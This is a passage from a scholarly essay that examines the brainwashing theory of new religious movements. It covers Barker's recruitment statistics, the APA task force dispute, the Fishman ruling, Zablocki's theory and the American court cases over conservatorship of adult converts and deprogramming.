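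Margaret Singer, who became the parents' leading expert, knew the prisoner research firsthand, having joined the Walter Reed Army Medical Center in 1953 and interviewed soldiers back from Korea. In the 1970s she began talking to former members of new religious movements, and concluded that their groups had achieved what the Chinese had achieved with prisoners, but without physical confinement. She testified to this in court, beginning with cases such as Katz, in which parents sought legal control of their adult children. Her main ally was Richard Ofshe, a sociologist who had studied Synanon, a California drug-treatment community that became an authoritarian religious group.

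Singer and Ofshe (1990), in *Thought Reform Programs and the Production of Psychiatric Casualties*, defended the extension by noting that the Chinese had used thought reform in universities and other schools as well as prisons. This is true, so imprisonment was never strictly necessary. But students at a revolutionary university lived under a government that was killing its opponents and would decide where they worked, while a student who walked out of a Unification Church weekend went back to her dormitory.

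Schein's own book gave them some support. In *United States v. Fishman* (1990), a ruling on whether Singer and Ofshe could testify, federal judge D. Lowell Jensen quoted a passage in which Schein applied his model wherever "physical, social or psychological forces" stop a person from leaving. Jensen took Schein and Lifton to be describing a continuum from extreme physical coercion to a wholly independent decision, with religious movements somewhere in between. Robbins allowed that such models had some value for understanding indoctrination in authoritarian groups, but added that the groups lacked a state's powers of coercion and that many of their members left voluntarily.

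In *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, Ofshe and Singer described three things that together let a group practise coercive persuasion without physically confining anyone. The recruit accepts a world view, fellow members watch him and report back to the organisation, and the organisation rewards or punishes him accordingly. The result is a "deployable agent", someone the organisation can send out and trust to do as it wishes. Ofshe and Singer also thought the newer programmes could be more powerful than the Chinese ones. The Chinese had mostly attacked political and social opinions, which are peripheral to a person's sense of self, whereas the newer groups attacked central elements, such as confidence in one's own perceptions and feelings.

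The theory plausibly explains how some tightly run communities keep their members in line, but it is less plausible as an account of recruitment. In the Molko case, where two former members sued the Unification Church in California, Singer defined coercive persuasion as manipulating the social influences around a recruit until he "loses the capacity to exercise his own free will and judgment". Those influences included flattery, affection, prayer, lectures, singing, hiking, constant company and talk about guilt. Under this definition, a process is coercive persuasion only if the recruit actually loses that capacity, so the loss needs separate evidence. Inferring it only from his decision to join is circular, because the loss is supposed to explain that decision.

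The encyclopedia entry *Extreme Influence* defines coercive persuasion even more loosely, as a programme that can greatly change behaviour and attitudes through "coercive tactics, persuasion, and/or interpersonal and group-based influence manipulations". Because of the "and/or", a programme could meet this definition without using coercive tactics.

Some groups do confine people, and the comparison with Chinese prisons fits them much better. Stephen Kent, in *Brainwashing in Scientology's Rehabilitation Project Force (RPF)*, applied the term "brainwashing" to a programme in which Scientology held staff members who had fallen out of favour. He also found that Scientology's own publications from the 1950s and 1960s discussed brainwashing techniques. But the people in Kent's case were already committed members, so it does not explain why anyone joins.

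### How many recruits joined

If Singer was right about recruitment, a large share of the people who went through it should have joined. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, set out to count how many did. Her study began after a member of the Unification Church complained to her that another sociologist was about to give a paper on the church based only on press reports and one disaffected former member. Barker replied that the sociologist had little choice, since the church did not admit researchers. The church eventually admitted her, but she spent about two years getting her terms, which included outside funding and a full list of British members from which to pick interviewees at random. She gave questionnaires to members and control groups, held interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

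Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. She reports in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011) that 90 per cent resisted the pressure to join, and that most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years.

Published versions of Barker's figures differ slightly. The American Psychological Association, in a brief for the Molko case, reported that fewer than 10 per cent had joined for more than a week and fewer than 4 per cent were still affiliated after two years. Sexton (1984), in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's book, rounded these to 10 and 4 per cent. Other writers give 8 per cent for those who joined for more than a week. The figures are consistent if, out of every 1,000 guests, about 900 had nothing more to do with the church, about 80 joined for more than a week, and a little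 under 40 were members two years later. The other 20 or so presumably stayed in touch or joined for only a few days.

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter got similar results from a smaller American study, published in 1980. Of 104 people who came to Unification Church workshops, 71 per cent left after the first two days. About nine people (9 per cent) eventually joined, and about six (fewer than 6 per cent) stayed for more than a year.

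Barker also found that members often came from happy families. When she asked people what ideal they had been pursuing when they met the church, members differed most from everyone else in answering that they were pursuing "something" but did not know what. The guests who looked most vulnerable tended not to join, although she had expected them to be the easiest to persuade. Sexton picked out a finding that counts against the church. Among American members, 18 per cent said they had learned it was Moon's church only after joining. By the standard of knowledge in the previous section, they had not validly consented when they joined, though the other 82 per cent at least knew whose church it was.

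This evidence all comes from one church, and the workshops Barker studied were in and around London, so her rates may not hold for the more deceptive centre at Booneville. But supporters of the brainwashing theory had not produced comparable figures. Barker (1986) wrote in *Religious Movements* that they had rarely studied current members. They relied mainly on former members, especially those who had gone through deprogramming, whose accounts were more hostile than those of people who had left on their own.

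### What a low success rate refutes

The techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible, since they failed on nine guests in ten and most of those who joined left within two years. Yet Barker recalls that from the mid-1970s many parents were told that their children had undergone nearly irresistible and irreversible techniques, and that they would need a deprogrammer to see their children again.

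Defenders of the theory replied that no serious person had claimed mind control worked on everyone, just as no one expects a painkiller to relieve every headache. They also thought 4 per cent was remarkably high. By their reckoning, only about 1 per cent of the people at Billy Graham's evangelistic rallies came forward at the end, and those who did went home to their families and jobs, whereas the Unification Church had turned 4 per cent of its guests into full-time missionaries.

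This comparison makes the church's methods look more effective than they were, because anyone could wander into a stadium for an evening, while Barker's guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with the group. Guests at a monastery's vocation weekend would be a fairer comparison. Even so, it's hard to believe that nearly 40 in every 1,000 guests would have become full-time followers of Moon without the workshop's influence.

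Whether it did so by disabling their judgement remains in dispute, and a success rate cannot settle that. A good mathematics teacher may convince the whole class without disabling anyone's judgement, while a drug that destroyed the judgement of one patient in 25 would still be dangerous. The prisoner studies also show this, since the Chinese made very few lasting converts, yet nobody doubts that their prisoners were under coercion.

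The Association and the scholars who joined its brief disagreed, arguing that scientists can observe behaviour but not free will, and that a situation is coercive to the extent that it narrows what most people do. By this measure, mugging someone at knifepoint is coercive because most people hand over their money, while begging by a healthy person is not very coercive because most people walk past. Since most workshop guests did not join the church, the signatories thought the only scientific conclusion was that its practices were not coercive.

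This is a poor definition of coercion. If a stranger offers everyone in the street a hundred dollars, nearly everyone will take it, so by this test the offer is about as coercive as the mugging. A weak threat that most people defy would hardly count as coercive. The signatories accepted that an average can hide a susceptible minority and that a practice might be coercive for some identifiable type of person, but they pointed out that Singer had not identified one. They added that even if she had, the common trait might be a desire for community or religious experience, and people with that desire might have good reason to join.

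The rates also mainly reflect the first weekend. Delgado thought that a recruit's capacity declined over weeks, but 71 per cent of Galanter's guests had gone home after two days. Of the roughly 30 who stayed on, about nine joined, close to a third. They may have stayed because they were already interested, or the longer programme may have influenced them. Galanter's percentages are consistent with both explanations.

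The number of people who left later is harder for the theory to explain, since they had lived with the alleged pressures for months. The sociologist James Richardson pointed out that more than 57,000 people had joined the Children of God over about 25 years, but that it had only about 3,000 adult members at the end of that period. A defender of the theory can answer that the members who stayed are the ones who lost their judgement. Testing this would require examining members' judgement directly, as Ungerleider and Wellisch had tried to do in 1979. They gave more than 50 members of such groups tests of intellect, personality and mental state, and found nothing to suggest that the members could not make sound decisions about themselves and their property. General tests might miss a difficulty that appeared only when someone questioned the group's doctrine, but the results count against the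 idea that conversion turns people into robots.

### What the American Psychological Association decided

In 1983 the American Psychological Association asked Singer to lead a task force on the subject. *Report of the APA Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986) covered religious groups, psychotherapy groups that had come to resemble them, and commercial seminars that promised to transform people in a few days. The task force proposed placing all forms of influence on a continuum. Its members included Michael Langone, who was active in the parents' movement, but no prominent critic of the brainwashing theory.

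Early in 1987, the Association signed a brief in the Molko case that called Singer's theory scientifically meaningless. Its own task force was still working on the theory, and the Association had not finished reviewing the report. On 24 March it asked to withdraw its name. It later said that its reasons were procedural and that it had never rejected the brief as wrong in substance. The individual scholars who had signed, including Barker, Richardson and Robbins, did not withdraw with it.

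The American Psychological Association (1987) rejected the task force's report on 11 May, in a memorandum from its Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology. The board said the report lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" that the Association required. It asked the task force's members not to circulate the report without mentioning the rejection, and warned them not to use their appointments to suggest that the Association agreed with them. It added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

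Two outside reviews came with the memorandum. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa called brainwashing a "sensationalist 'explanation'" that explained nothing, and compared part of the report to a supermarket tabloid. He had no sympathy for Moon or Scientology, but he thought psychologists knew very little about techniques of persuasion and should admit it. Jeffrey Fisher of the University of Connecticut thought the task force had an almost impossible job, because "no good, hard data exist", but objected that it had still drawn firm conclusions from press stories and self-selected cases. For instance, he could find no data behind the report's claim that a significant percentage of members came to clear harm. He also noted that the report spent much of its length on religious groups but made no recommendations about them.

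Singer's supporters later argued, with some grounds, that the board had rejected only a draft. In the American Psychological Association's *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986* (1986), an official told the task force that the board's steering committee hoped to see a clean final version, with complete references, by early spring. Beit-Hallahmi also called what he had read a draft. But the board headed its memorandum "Final Report of the Task Force", and the reviewers objected mainly to the evidence and reasoning. A fuller list of references would not have fixed those problems.

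Both sides have made too much of the episode. The board decided that one report was not good enough, and expressly declined to take a position on whether coercive persuasion happens in religious groups. Its neutrality doesn't justify confining a convert on the strength of the theory, because saying that the profession doesn't know whether these techniques disable judgement gives no one grounds for acting as though they do.

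Singer and Ofshe sued the Association and several scholars in 1992, alleging a conspiracy to discredit them. They lost, and a judge ordered them to pay $80,000 of the defendants' legal costs.

### The Fishman ruling

Steven Fishman faced 11 counts of mail fraud for using false claims to get money from shareholder lawsuits between 1983 and 1988. He pleaded insanity and argued that brainwashing by the Church of Scientology had contributed to his state of mind. He said he had been a member since 1979, but the government said he had joined in 1986, after most of the alleged crimes. His lawyer wanted Singer to testify that the church's techniques had combined with a long-standing disorder to cloud Fishman's reasoning. Ofshe would have told the jury that Scientology had manipulated Fishman for nearly ten years and used him as a "fall guy" in its own fraud.

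Federal courts in California then followed the Frye rule, which let an expert rely on a theory only if it was generally accepted in its field, so Jensen did not have to decide whether the theory was true. He had statements from reputable psychologists and sociologists, evenly split between those who supported Singer and Ofshe and those who opposed them. Neither of the relevant professional bodies had endorsed their views. The American Sociological Association had signed a brief against Singer's theory in May 1989, but withdrew that August after Ofshe and other members protested. Lifton himself had written that cults were not primarily a psychiatric problem and urged psychiatrists "to avoid playing God". Jensen wrote that the evidence established at most that the experts "disagree as to whether or not there is agreement".

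In April 1990 he therefore excluded all testimony that relied on thought reform. He excluded Ofshe altogether, partly because Ofshe had no training in diagnosing mental illness. Singer could still give her opinion of Fishman's mental state at the time of the crimes, as long as she did not base it on her theory of how the church had influenced him.

Jensen rejected one of the government's arguments against the theory, that Lifton and Schein regarded extreme force as essential to thought reform. He thought prosecutors had misread them. He also misdated the Association's rejection of the task force's report to October 1988, about 17 months after the board's memorandum, and did not mention that the board had declined to take a position.

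The ruling has since been overstated. Bitter Winter, a magazine hostile to the brainwashing theory, reported Jensen as concluding that brainwashing and mind control "did not represent meaningful scientific concepts". He used almost these words, but to describe what the Association had argued in the Molko brief. He himself found that the theory lacked general acceptance. The magazine's claim that the case was the beginning of the end for such theories in American courts is better supported, since several later judges also refused to hear Singer.

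There was good reason to be strict. The signatories of the Molko brief had worried that jurors who already disliked a religion would be too ready to believe an expert who condemned it. Barker describes a survey in Washington, DC, in January 1979, two months after Jonestown, that included an invented group in a list of religious movements. One in ten respondents claimed to have heard of the invented group, and more than a quarter disapproved of it.

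### Zablocki's narrower theory

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki thought that his colleagues had discarded a useful idea. He studied religious groups by living with them, washing dishes and praying alongside members. In *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*, he describes repeatedly meeting people who had lost weight, withdrawn and become impossible to talk to. At first he took this for the kind of spiritual crisis that Christian mystics have described, but he changed his mind after reading Lifton and Schein.

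In *The Blacklisting of a Concept* (1997), Zablocki complained that the word "brainwashing" had become too emotionally charged for scholars to discuss its scientific merits calmly, and that sociologists of religion had in effect blacklisted it. He had a point, because the rejection of Singer's report and testimony had no bearing on a theory that neither of them contained. But Barker and Richardson had collected evidence against one version of brainwashing rather than simply refusing to discuss it, and Zablocki's own version drops most of the claims that their evidence counts against.

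He published the theory in 2001 and reprinted it four years later, in Zablocki (2005). It makes no attempt to explain why people join. He assumes that a charismatic leader can attract followers by ordinary means, and asks how some of those followers become deployable agents, which he defines as people who go on obeying when nobody is watching. He thinks that this sometimes happens as follows:

1. The group strips away the member's old identity. It attacks his former convictions and relationships, demands repeated confessions, and alternates harshness with affection.
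2. The member starts to rely on the group for his beliefs and for comfort.
3. He goes through a symbolic death and rebirth, and comes to regard the new convictions as his own.
4. He is now ready to believe whatever the leader currently teaches, and his self-esteem depends on belonging.
5. The thought of leaving has therefore become terrible to him, and he will do almost anything to avoid expulsion.

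Zablocki described the last step in terms of exit costs, meaning how much a person thinks he would lose by leaving. In principle, one could measure them by the smallest bribe that would get him to leave, so someone who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than someone who would not leave for less than $1,000,000. Zablocki admitted that exit costs would be hard to measure this way because in most groups they are emotional and spiritual.

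He also tried to predict which groups would use such a programme. It makes sense only if a group saves more resources by watching its members less closely than it uses to run the programme. Groups that send members out alone to raise money or recruit should therefore be more likely to use it than groups whose members all live together.

Barker's figures cover workshop guests, so they have almost no bearing on this theory, which is about a minority of committed members. Zablocki also denied making any claim about free will, which he agreed could not be tested scientifically. On that point he sided with the signatories of the Molko brief against Singer.

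Dick Anthony, the psychologist who had earlier attacked Delgado's evidence, did not believe Zablocki. In a 103-page chapter, Anthony argued that every brainwashing theory is an attempt to separate voluntary from involuntary conduct, and that Zablocki had brought back loss of free will under other names, such as "deployable agent". He also thought Zablocki neglected the motives people bring with them. Zablocki replied by breaking the chapter into 98 propositions and marking each on whether it disputed his theory, whether it was relevant and whether it was correct. He found that none passed all three tests, but his own marking is weaker evidence than an independent assessment would be.

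Zablocki did have good answers to particular objections. Anthony had objected that members of these groups do not show the disorientation the theory describes. Zablocki replied that the stress belongs to the process and passes when it ends, much as people can be agitated during a courtship and calm at the wedding. As for motives, he said he had described a mechanism of influence, which researchers could then use to find out why some people resist.

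High exit costs don't by themselves show that something has gone wrong, because a member may love the life she would be leaving. Nina, after six years, might refuse a million dollars to leave. Zablocki would say that an observer also has to find both the process that produced the costs and terror at the thought of leaving. That is reasonable, but it requires knowing a great deal about a particular group and a particular member, which no one could learn from the group's name or a daughter's letters home.

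The theory also supports less than deprogrammers needed. It supports their premise about the origin of a member's values only for some members of some groups, and in Zablocki's account even those members enter the process voluntarily. If a member stays because leaving is hard, the obvious remedy is to make leaving easier by offering help, as Khader's approach would. A family that seizes her by force may well make leaving harder, because she now has reason to fear the people she would be returning to.

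Later sociologists have not resolved the dispute. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* (2020) reviews the exchanges between Zablocki and Anthony, and a similar one between Kent and the sociologist Lorne Dawson. It finds that the participants never made clear whether "brainwashing" meant a psychological condition or a social programme. The difference matters greatly for the rescue argument, because observing a group's practices can show that it runs the programme, but a rescuer needs to show that a particular convert is in the condition.

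### Coercive control and recent work

Academics are still divided over the theory, though the debate has shifted. Several writers in *Nova Religio*, the main journal on new religions, now study brainwashing as an accusation. Hoesly argues that it carried anti-Asian prejudice from the Korean War into the campaign against Moon's Korean church. King finds that the Cold War writers who formulated the concept were already drawing on religious ideas, including evil magic. Urich argues that the word has no analytical use in the study of religions because the accusation does so much to make people shun or repress a group. These histories help explain why the theory spread so easily, but they do not show that it is false, since people can believe a true theory for bad reasons.

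Others think the idea is worth keeping. Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that brainwashing is more than a relic of the Cold War, and that elements of it appear in cults, social media, AI and cryptocurrency culture. Applying the word so widely makes it harder to say what it excludes, which was also the problem with *Extreme Influence*. Metz's 2025 account of unlearning agency describes the damage more precisely.

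Many critics of high-demand groups, a term some researchers now use for groups that ask for a member's whole life, have turned to the idea of coercive control. The sociologist Evan Stark popularised it in 2007 in writing about domestic abuse. He described men who rule their partners by isolating them, watching them, taking their money and regulating the details of daily life, often with little physical violence. England and Wales made such conduct a crime in 2015, but only between partners and family members. In April 2025 the parliament of Victoria, Australia, opened an inquiry into how cults and fringe groups recruit and control people, which raised the question of whether coercive control laws should cover such groups.

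Coercive control avoids some of the difficulties of the older theory. A court can ask whether a leader took a member's wages, read her letters and punished her for telephoning her mother, without having to decide whether her will was free. In 2024 France went further and made it a crime to put or keep someone in a state of psychological subjection by serious or repeated pressure, or by techniques likely to impair judgement. A French court may therefore have to decide whether a technique is likely to impair judgement, the question on which Jensen found the experts unable to agree.

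No study comparable to Barker's work on recruitment has yet followed a large, unselected set of members of high-demand groups over time and counted how many come under coercive control. Most of what researchers know comes from former members who are willing to talk. These people are a good source on what a leader did to them, but researchers can't use their accounts to estimate how common such control is. The concept of coercive control also gives a rescuer no new authority. Laws against it let the state punish the controller, and a family that locks up a convert and takes away her telephone is doing several of the things that Stark described.

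## Incapacity: court-ordered control of converts and suits against the groups

Even if coercive persuasion produced a convert's faith, a rescuer must still show that the convert cannot judge the matter now. American probate courts had a procedure for deciding a similar question, whether a person could manage their own affairs. By 1976 parents' lawyers were using it to get custody of adult converts. With a judge's order, a family could have sheriff's deputies fetch the convert, and the deprogrammers could say that the confinement was lawful without arguing that it was necessary.

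### A law written mainly to protect property

California created conservatorship in 1957. The Supreme Court of California explained in 1975 that legislators had meant it to cover many more people than guardianship did, including adults who were "neither insane nor incompetent" but needed direction in managing their affairs. A relative could ask for control of someone's property, of the person, or of both. A conservator of the person could decide where in the state that person lived. A judge who saw good cause could appoint a temporary conservator until the full hearing, with or without telling the person concerned. Skipping notice let the judge act before, for example, an old man signed away his savings to a swindler.

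The statute gave two main grounds for an order. One was that an adult could not properly care for himself or his property because of age, illness, addiction or some other cause. The other was that he was "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons", for any of those causes "or for any other cause".

The phrase about artful persons came from an 1891 statute, which used it only for people who were easy to deceive because they were unable to manage. The 1957 wording made being easy to deceive a ground by itself. Parents' lawyers therefore did not have to prove that a convert was ill, confused or unable to look after herself. They could argue that recruiters who hid their church's name were artful and designing, and offer the conversion as proof that she was likely to be deceived.

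This wording also raised concerns outside the debate over new religions. *On Being Imposed Upon by Artful Or Designing Persons* (Alexander, 1977) is mainly about old people forced into institutions.

### Five converts in San Francisco

In March 1977 the parents of five Unification Church members asked a San Francisco judge to make them temporary conservators of their children, according to the appeal opinion in *Katz v. Superior Court* (Sims, 1977). The converts, Jacqueline Katz, Barbara Underwood, Leslie Brown, Jan Kaplan and John Hovard, were all over 21. All the parents filed the same declaration, saying that their child had changed abruptly and appeared to be a victim of "hypnosis, mesmerism, and/or brain washing". They asked for power to have the child examined by people of their choice, including "lay persons", and to resist any attempt by the child to leave.

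The hearing lasted more than two weeks. The parents' lawyer told the judge that they had come to a probate court because brainwashing was not a crime. He promised to prove that the church had used hunger, lack of sleep, isolation, fear and guilt, as captors had in Korea. The proposed cure was "reality-inducing therapy", which consisted of enough food and sleep, books on coercive persuasion, and talks with former members. The director of the rehabilitation centre in Tucson, himself a former member, acknowledged that deprogrammers told people they could not leave.

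Barbara Underwood's father testified that his 25-year-old daughter had once been curious and critical. He said that after four years in the church she cared about almost nothing else, and even her voice had become higher. Under cross-examination he agreed she looked healthy. He thought she had a mind of her own but that it was "controlled like someone under hypnosis".

The parents' psychiatrist and the psychologist, Margaret Singer, had jointly interviewed each convert for about an hour and a quarter. The psychiatrist drew up one list of symptoms for all five: poor memories of childhood, limited vocabularies, wide eyes, a fixed, childlike smile, little knowledge of current events and little interest in personal goals. He attributed these to coercive persuasion and thought that Underwood was likely to be deceived by artful persons. But he also said that she was not psychotic, had no standard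 psychiatric diagnosis and showed no sign of getting rapidly worse over the next 30 days. Singer had asked the converts to draw pictures, which she thought resembled the drawings of prisoners of war. She called the situation an emergency, though she conceded that her findings fitted no category in the standard diagnostic manual.

The converts called their own psychiatrist and psychologist. The psychiatrist, who also had a law degree and had opposed legislation of this kind, said that coercive persuasion was speculative unless it involved drugs, hypnosis, captivity or some greater fear. Alan Scheflin and Edward Opton, whom Robbins cites, similarly argued in a 1978 book that true brainwashing requires prison walls and guards. The psychologist gave the five converts three tests that he said would have revealed the symptoms seen in prisoners of war, and he found none. All five testified that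 they wanted to stay. Leslie Brown had once left, thought about it for four days and gone back.

Judge Lee Vavuris granted all five orders on 24 March. He made no findings of fact, so nobody could tell whether he had accepted the experts' theory. One of his reasons, he said, was that "I could see the love here of a parent for his child", and he did not even have to go beyond that. He called the bond never-ending, however old the child, but a parent's love is not evidence that a 25-year-old cannot think.

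The orders were to last about 30 days, until a hearing on 27 April. A parent had to stay with the convert at all times, and after 28 March the parents could take the converts out of California. The converts' lawyers went to the appeal court at once. On 28 March that court let the parents keep custody but forbade them to use anyone to change the converts' beliefs. The next day the lawyers complained that the parents were disobeying its order.

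By 31 March Underwood had dismissed her lawyers, hired one from Arizona and consented to a conservatorship. Her former lawyers told the court they could not find out whether she had done so freely. Katz and Brown had signed similar papers by 11 April, and the court dismissed all three petitions. It decided the case for Kaplan and Hovard alone, although the case is still named after Katz.

Three of the five signed while their parents had custody of them, and the court never established whether they had asked to see deprogrammers or whether the parents had broken its order. This weakens any claim by a deprogrammer that the three had recovered their judgement within three weeks. The court dropped the contempt charges, partly to avoid disrupting families that had probably settled down. Even if argument alone changed the three converts' minds, they must have been able to follow an argument when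 it began, which counts against the claim of incapacity. The parents would then have to say that the converts were able to reason but refused to listen, and that does not justify putting an adult under someone else's control.

### Why the appeal court reversed the orders

Sims and two colleagues set aside the orders for Kaplan and Hovard on three grounds: the statute was too vague, neither convert was disabled enough, and the orders violated their religious freedom.

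Sims accepted that the phrase about artful and designing persons might have some meaning when the issue was lost property, which a court can measure, but he found it "too vague to be applied in the world of ideas". An order that takes away an adult's liberty has to meet the standard of a criminal law, so people must be able to tell what would expose them to it. Someone looking for salvation could not tell when she might end up in another person's custody. A judge also could not measure deceit in religion without an agreed truth to compare it with. Sims added that in an age of television and psychological salesmanship, everyone meets artful and designing persons all the time.

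The ground concerning disability is the strongest one against the rescue argument. Sims conceded that some of the testimony, if true, showed that coercive persuasion had made the converts easy to deceive, but he still found no authority for the orders. California's mental health law allowed the state to confine a harmless adult for treatment only if the person was "gravely disabled", meaning unable to provide for basic needs such as food, clothing or shelter. The converts came nowhere near meeting that standard. If brainwashing had left them with a mental disability, their parents would have to prove it under the mental health law and its safeguards. "To do less is to license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control," Sims wrote. In effect, he accepted for the sake of argument that coercive persuasion had produced the converts' beliefs, but refused to infer incapacity from this.

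One could object that the test of grave disability measures only whether someone can survive, and so misses impaired judgment. A man who believes his neighbours are poisoning him may still be able to cook his own dinner. Doctors now usually ask whether a patient can understand and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, which a patient may be able to do for one decision but not another. A parent could argue that a convert manages well in daily life but cannot reason about her church.

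This objection has some force, but the case in San Francisco would still have failed. The doctors' approach would have required the experts to ask each convert what the church demanded, what she had given up, what its critics said and why she disagreed. The psychiatrist's list mostly described how the converts differed from their former selves and from other people their age. There is also a good reason to use a crude test before locking someone up. Judges can tell fairly reliably whether a woman is feeding herself, but they are much more likely to mistake an unwelcome conclusion for an inability to reason.

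The California legislature had reached a similar view. From 1 July 1977, an amended statute allowed courts to order control of a person only if she could not provide for her physical health, food, clothing or shelter. It mentioned fraud and undue influence only as grounds for control of property. Sims therefore acknowledged that his reading of the old law might have little value as precedent, but judges in other states used it.

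### Whether asking about coercion puts the faith on trial

On religious freedom, the parents argued that the only issue was whether the church had deprived their children of the power to reason, and that the case was not about religion. Sims asked in reply whether a court is not investigating the validity of a convert's faith when it has to decide if faith or coercive persuasion caused the convert's change of life.

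Taken literally, the argument would rule out inquiries that courts can properly make. The US Supreme Court held in Ballard (1944) that a jury may not decide whether a religious doctrine is true, but what caused a belief is a separate question. If recruiters had secretly drugged Hovard for a month, a court could establish that without considering whether Moon was the Messiah. Courts also decide whether someone pressured a dying man into changing his will, and they need not judge the creed of the church that inherits.

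Sims's argument is much stronger against the evidence the parents offered. Their psychiatrist inferred a hidden process from the converts' behavior, and the parents did not prove drugging or captivity. Much of that behavior was devotion. The converts worried about being selfish, worked as much as 20 hours a day, had lost interest in careers and defended their church. A judge who treats these things as symptoms has assumed that a sound mind would not choose such a life. Without that assumption, he has no way to tell a coerced convert from a devout one.

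The parents could have avoided some of this difficulty by proving specific acts, such as recruiters concealing information or someone stopping the converts from leaving. But a group's conduct does not establish a convert's present capacity. The orders also burdened belief itself, because they were meant to help deprogrammers change what the converts believed.

### Orders without notice and without incapacity

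Unlike the five converts in San Francisco, Marcus Rankin, 22, did not get to answer the case against him. He belonged to the Unification Church and lived in Missouri. His parents hired Wayne Howard, an Arizona lawyer, who filed a guardianship petition in Pottawatomie County, Kansas, and falsely stated that Rankin lived there. On Christmas Day 1976, a probate judge who was not a lawyer issued the papers without notifying Rankin. His father then flew him to Kansas for what Rankin thought was a social visit. Rankin was taken from there in custody to a motel room in Arizona, and he escaped after nine days of deprogramming.

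Rankin sued. Judges are normally immune from claims for damages so they can decide cases without fear. Wright (1980), in *Rankin v. Howard*, held that this judge might have lost his immunity if he had privately agreed in advance to grant the petition, or had known he had no authority over a Missouri resident. Rankin's father supported the allegation of a private agreement in a sworn statement. The lawyers could be liable even if the judge was immune. Wright quoted an 1896 Kansas decision warning that without notice and a hearing "the most sane members of the community might be adjudged insane".

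In 1986, a larger panel of the same federal appeal court overruled the part of this decision about private agreements. Judge Skopil wrote for the panel that a judge was immune even from a claim that he had conspired to fix the outcome of a case. Converts could still threaten to sue the people who had obtained an order, which was probably the more effective deterrent.

Walter Taylor's case is the clearest example of an order that did not rest on incapacity. He was 21 and lived in an Old Catholic monastery in Oklahoma City. In July 1976 his father hired the Freedom of Thought Foundation in Tucson. Before filing anything, Howard and another of the foundation's lawyers, Michael Trauscht, visited a judge named John Benson and asked him to hear the case. Deputies collected Taylor from the monastery. *Taylor v. Gilmartin* (Doyle, 1982) reports that Benson found Taylor normal but still appointed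 his father temporary guardian. Benson reasoned that the family's right to know that Taylor had decided to spend his life in a monastery probably outweighed, for a time, Taylor's right to be free.

The deprogrammers took Taylor to a motel in Akron, Ohio, the same day. He testified that they shouted at him in shifts, kept him from sleeping, threw cold water on him, tore off his clothes, cut his hair and beard, and threatened him with beatings and a mental hospital. No psychologist examined him until nine days after the order. They sent him to a house in Phoenix for rehabilitation, but he later escaped and went back to his religious life. Christianity Today's *Deprogramming Cults Fight Back* reported that he sued twelve people, including his parents, for $3.3 million.

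At the trial, a jury rejected Taylor's claim of assault and battery, and the judge did not let it consider his claims of false imprisonment and emotional distress. Doyle disagreed with the judge, reasoning that Oklahoma law required five days' notice and did not provide for this kind of temporary guardianship of an adult. Benson's order was therefore void and could not protect the people who had acted on it. Doyle had to view the evidence in Taylor's favour at that stage, so he did not establish that every detail of the captivity was true, but Benson's reasoning was on the record.

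These cases, including the one in San Francisco, don't show that independent judges repeatedly found converts incapable. Howard and Trauscht worked on both Rankin's case and Taylor's, and two Arizona lawyers helped present the parents' case in San Francisco. Vavuris stressed parental love, Benson relied on the family's right to know, and Rankin's judge may have decided before he saw a petition.

In 1983 an Oklahoma judge tried to describe a convert's incapacity. Robin Polin was 18 and had been deaf from birth. Her Jewish parents objected when she became a Christian, and her father, who had never learned to communicate with her in sign language, told her to conform or leave. She left on 26 April 1983. Two days later her parents asked a court to declare her incompetent. After a five-day trial, the judge said that she was "judgmentally immature" and that artful persons could manipulate her.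 He said her religious choice had played no part in his decision. Moishe Rosen had warned that year that people might mistake such conversions for coercion.

Writing for the Oklahoma Supreme Court in *Matter of Guardianship of Polin*, Barnes (1983) reversed the order. Polin had above-average intelligence, a driving licence and plans for college, and had held summer jobs. Citing Katz, Barnes limited the test of artful and designing persons to the protection of property. He held that incompetence required a loss of the power to reason, or an inability to understand ordinary affairs and act sensibly in them. He took this test from a 1925 case about a landlord whose tenant had cheated him. The judges in that case wrote that if being cheated proved incompetence, "the bulk of the business of this country would be conducted by guardians".

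### The New York bills

Legislators could try to reduce vagueness by writing a more specific law. In 1980 the New York legislature passed a bill that would have let courts appoint temporary guardians for members of groups that recruited deceptively and used methods such as isolation, lack of sleep or very long working hours. The court would also have had to find that the member had changed suddenly and radically and had impaired judgement. Governor Hugh Carey vetoed the bill. In 1981 the legislature passed another version, which named repetitious chanting and peer pressure as signs of coercive persuasion, and Carey vetoed that too.

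The 1980 bill was better than the old California statute because it required impaired judgement as well as a risk of deception. But almost any serious conversion involves a sudden, radical change of life, and many respectable religious orders isolate novices and wake them early. A judge who took those features as evidence of impairment would reason much as the parents' psychiatrist had. The requirement that the group had recruited deceptively would have excluded most monasteries, but deceptive recruitment does not show whether a member can now decide for herself.

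### Suing the group instead

Former members also sued the people who had recruited them. The most important of these cases came from the Unification Church's centre at Booneville.

David Molko was a 27-year-old law graduate, unsure what to do with his life, when two men spoke to him at a San Francisco bus stop in January 1979. They said they belonged to an international community of socially conscious people and, when he asked, denied any religious connection. After dinner at their house he went with them to Booneville, where someone accompanied him even to the bathroom. On his second full day he asked another member whether the group had links to a religious organisation, and she also said no. On his twelfth day of group activities he learned that he was with the Unification Church. He was angry but stayed, later gave the church $6,000, and became a formal member. Deprogrammers hired by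 his parents seized him as he left the California bar examination, and after three days he gave up the church.

Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student, asked at Booneville whether her hosts were "Moonies". They said no, and admitted the truth 22 days after meeting her. She too stayed and later joined, and she remained a member until deprogrammers hired by her parents took her off a street in Los Angeles.

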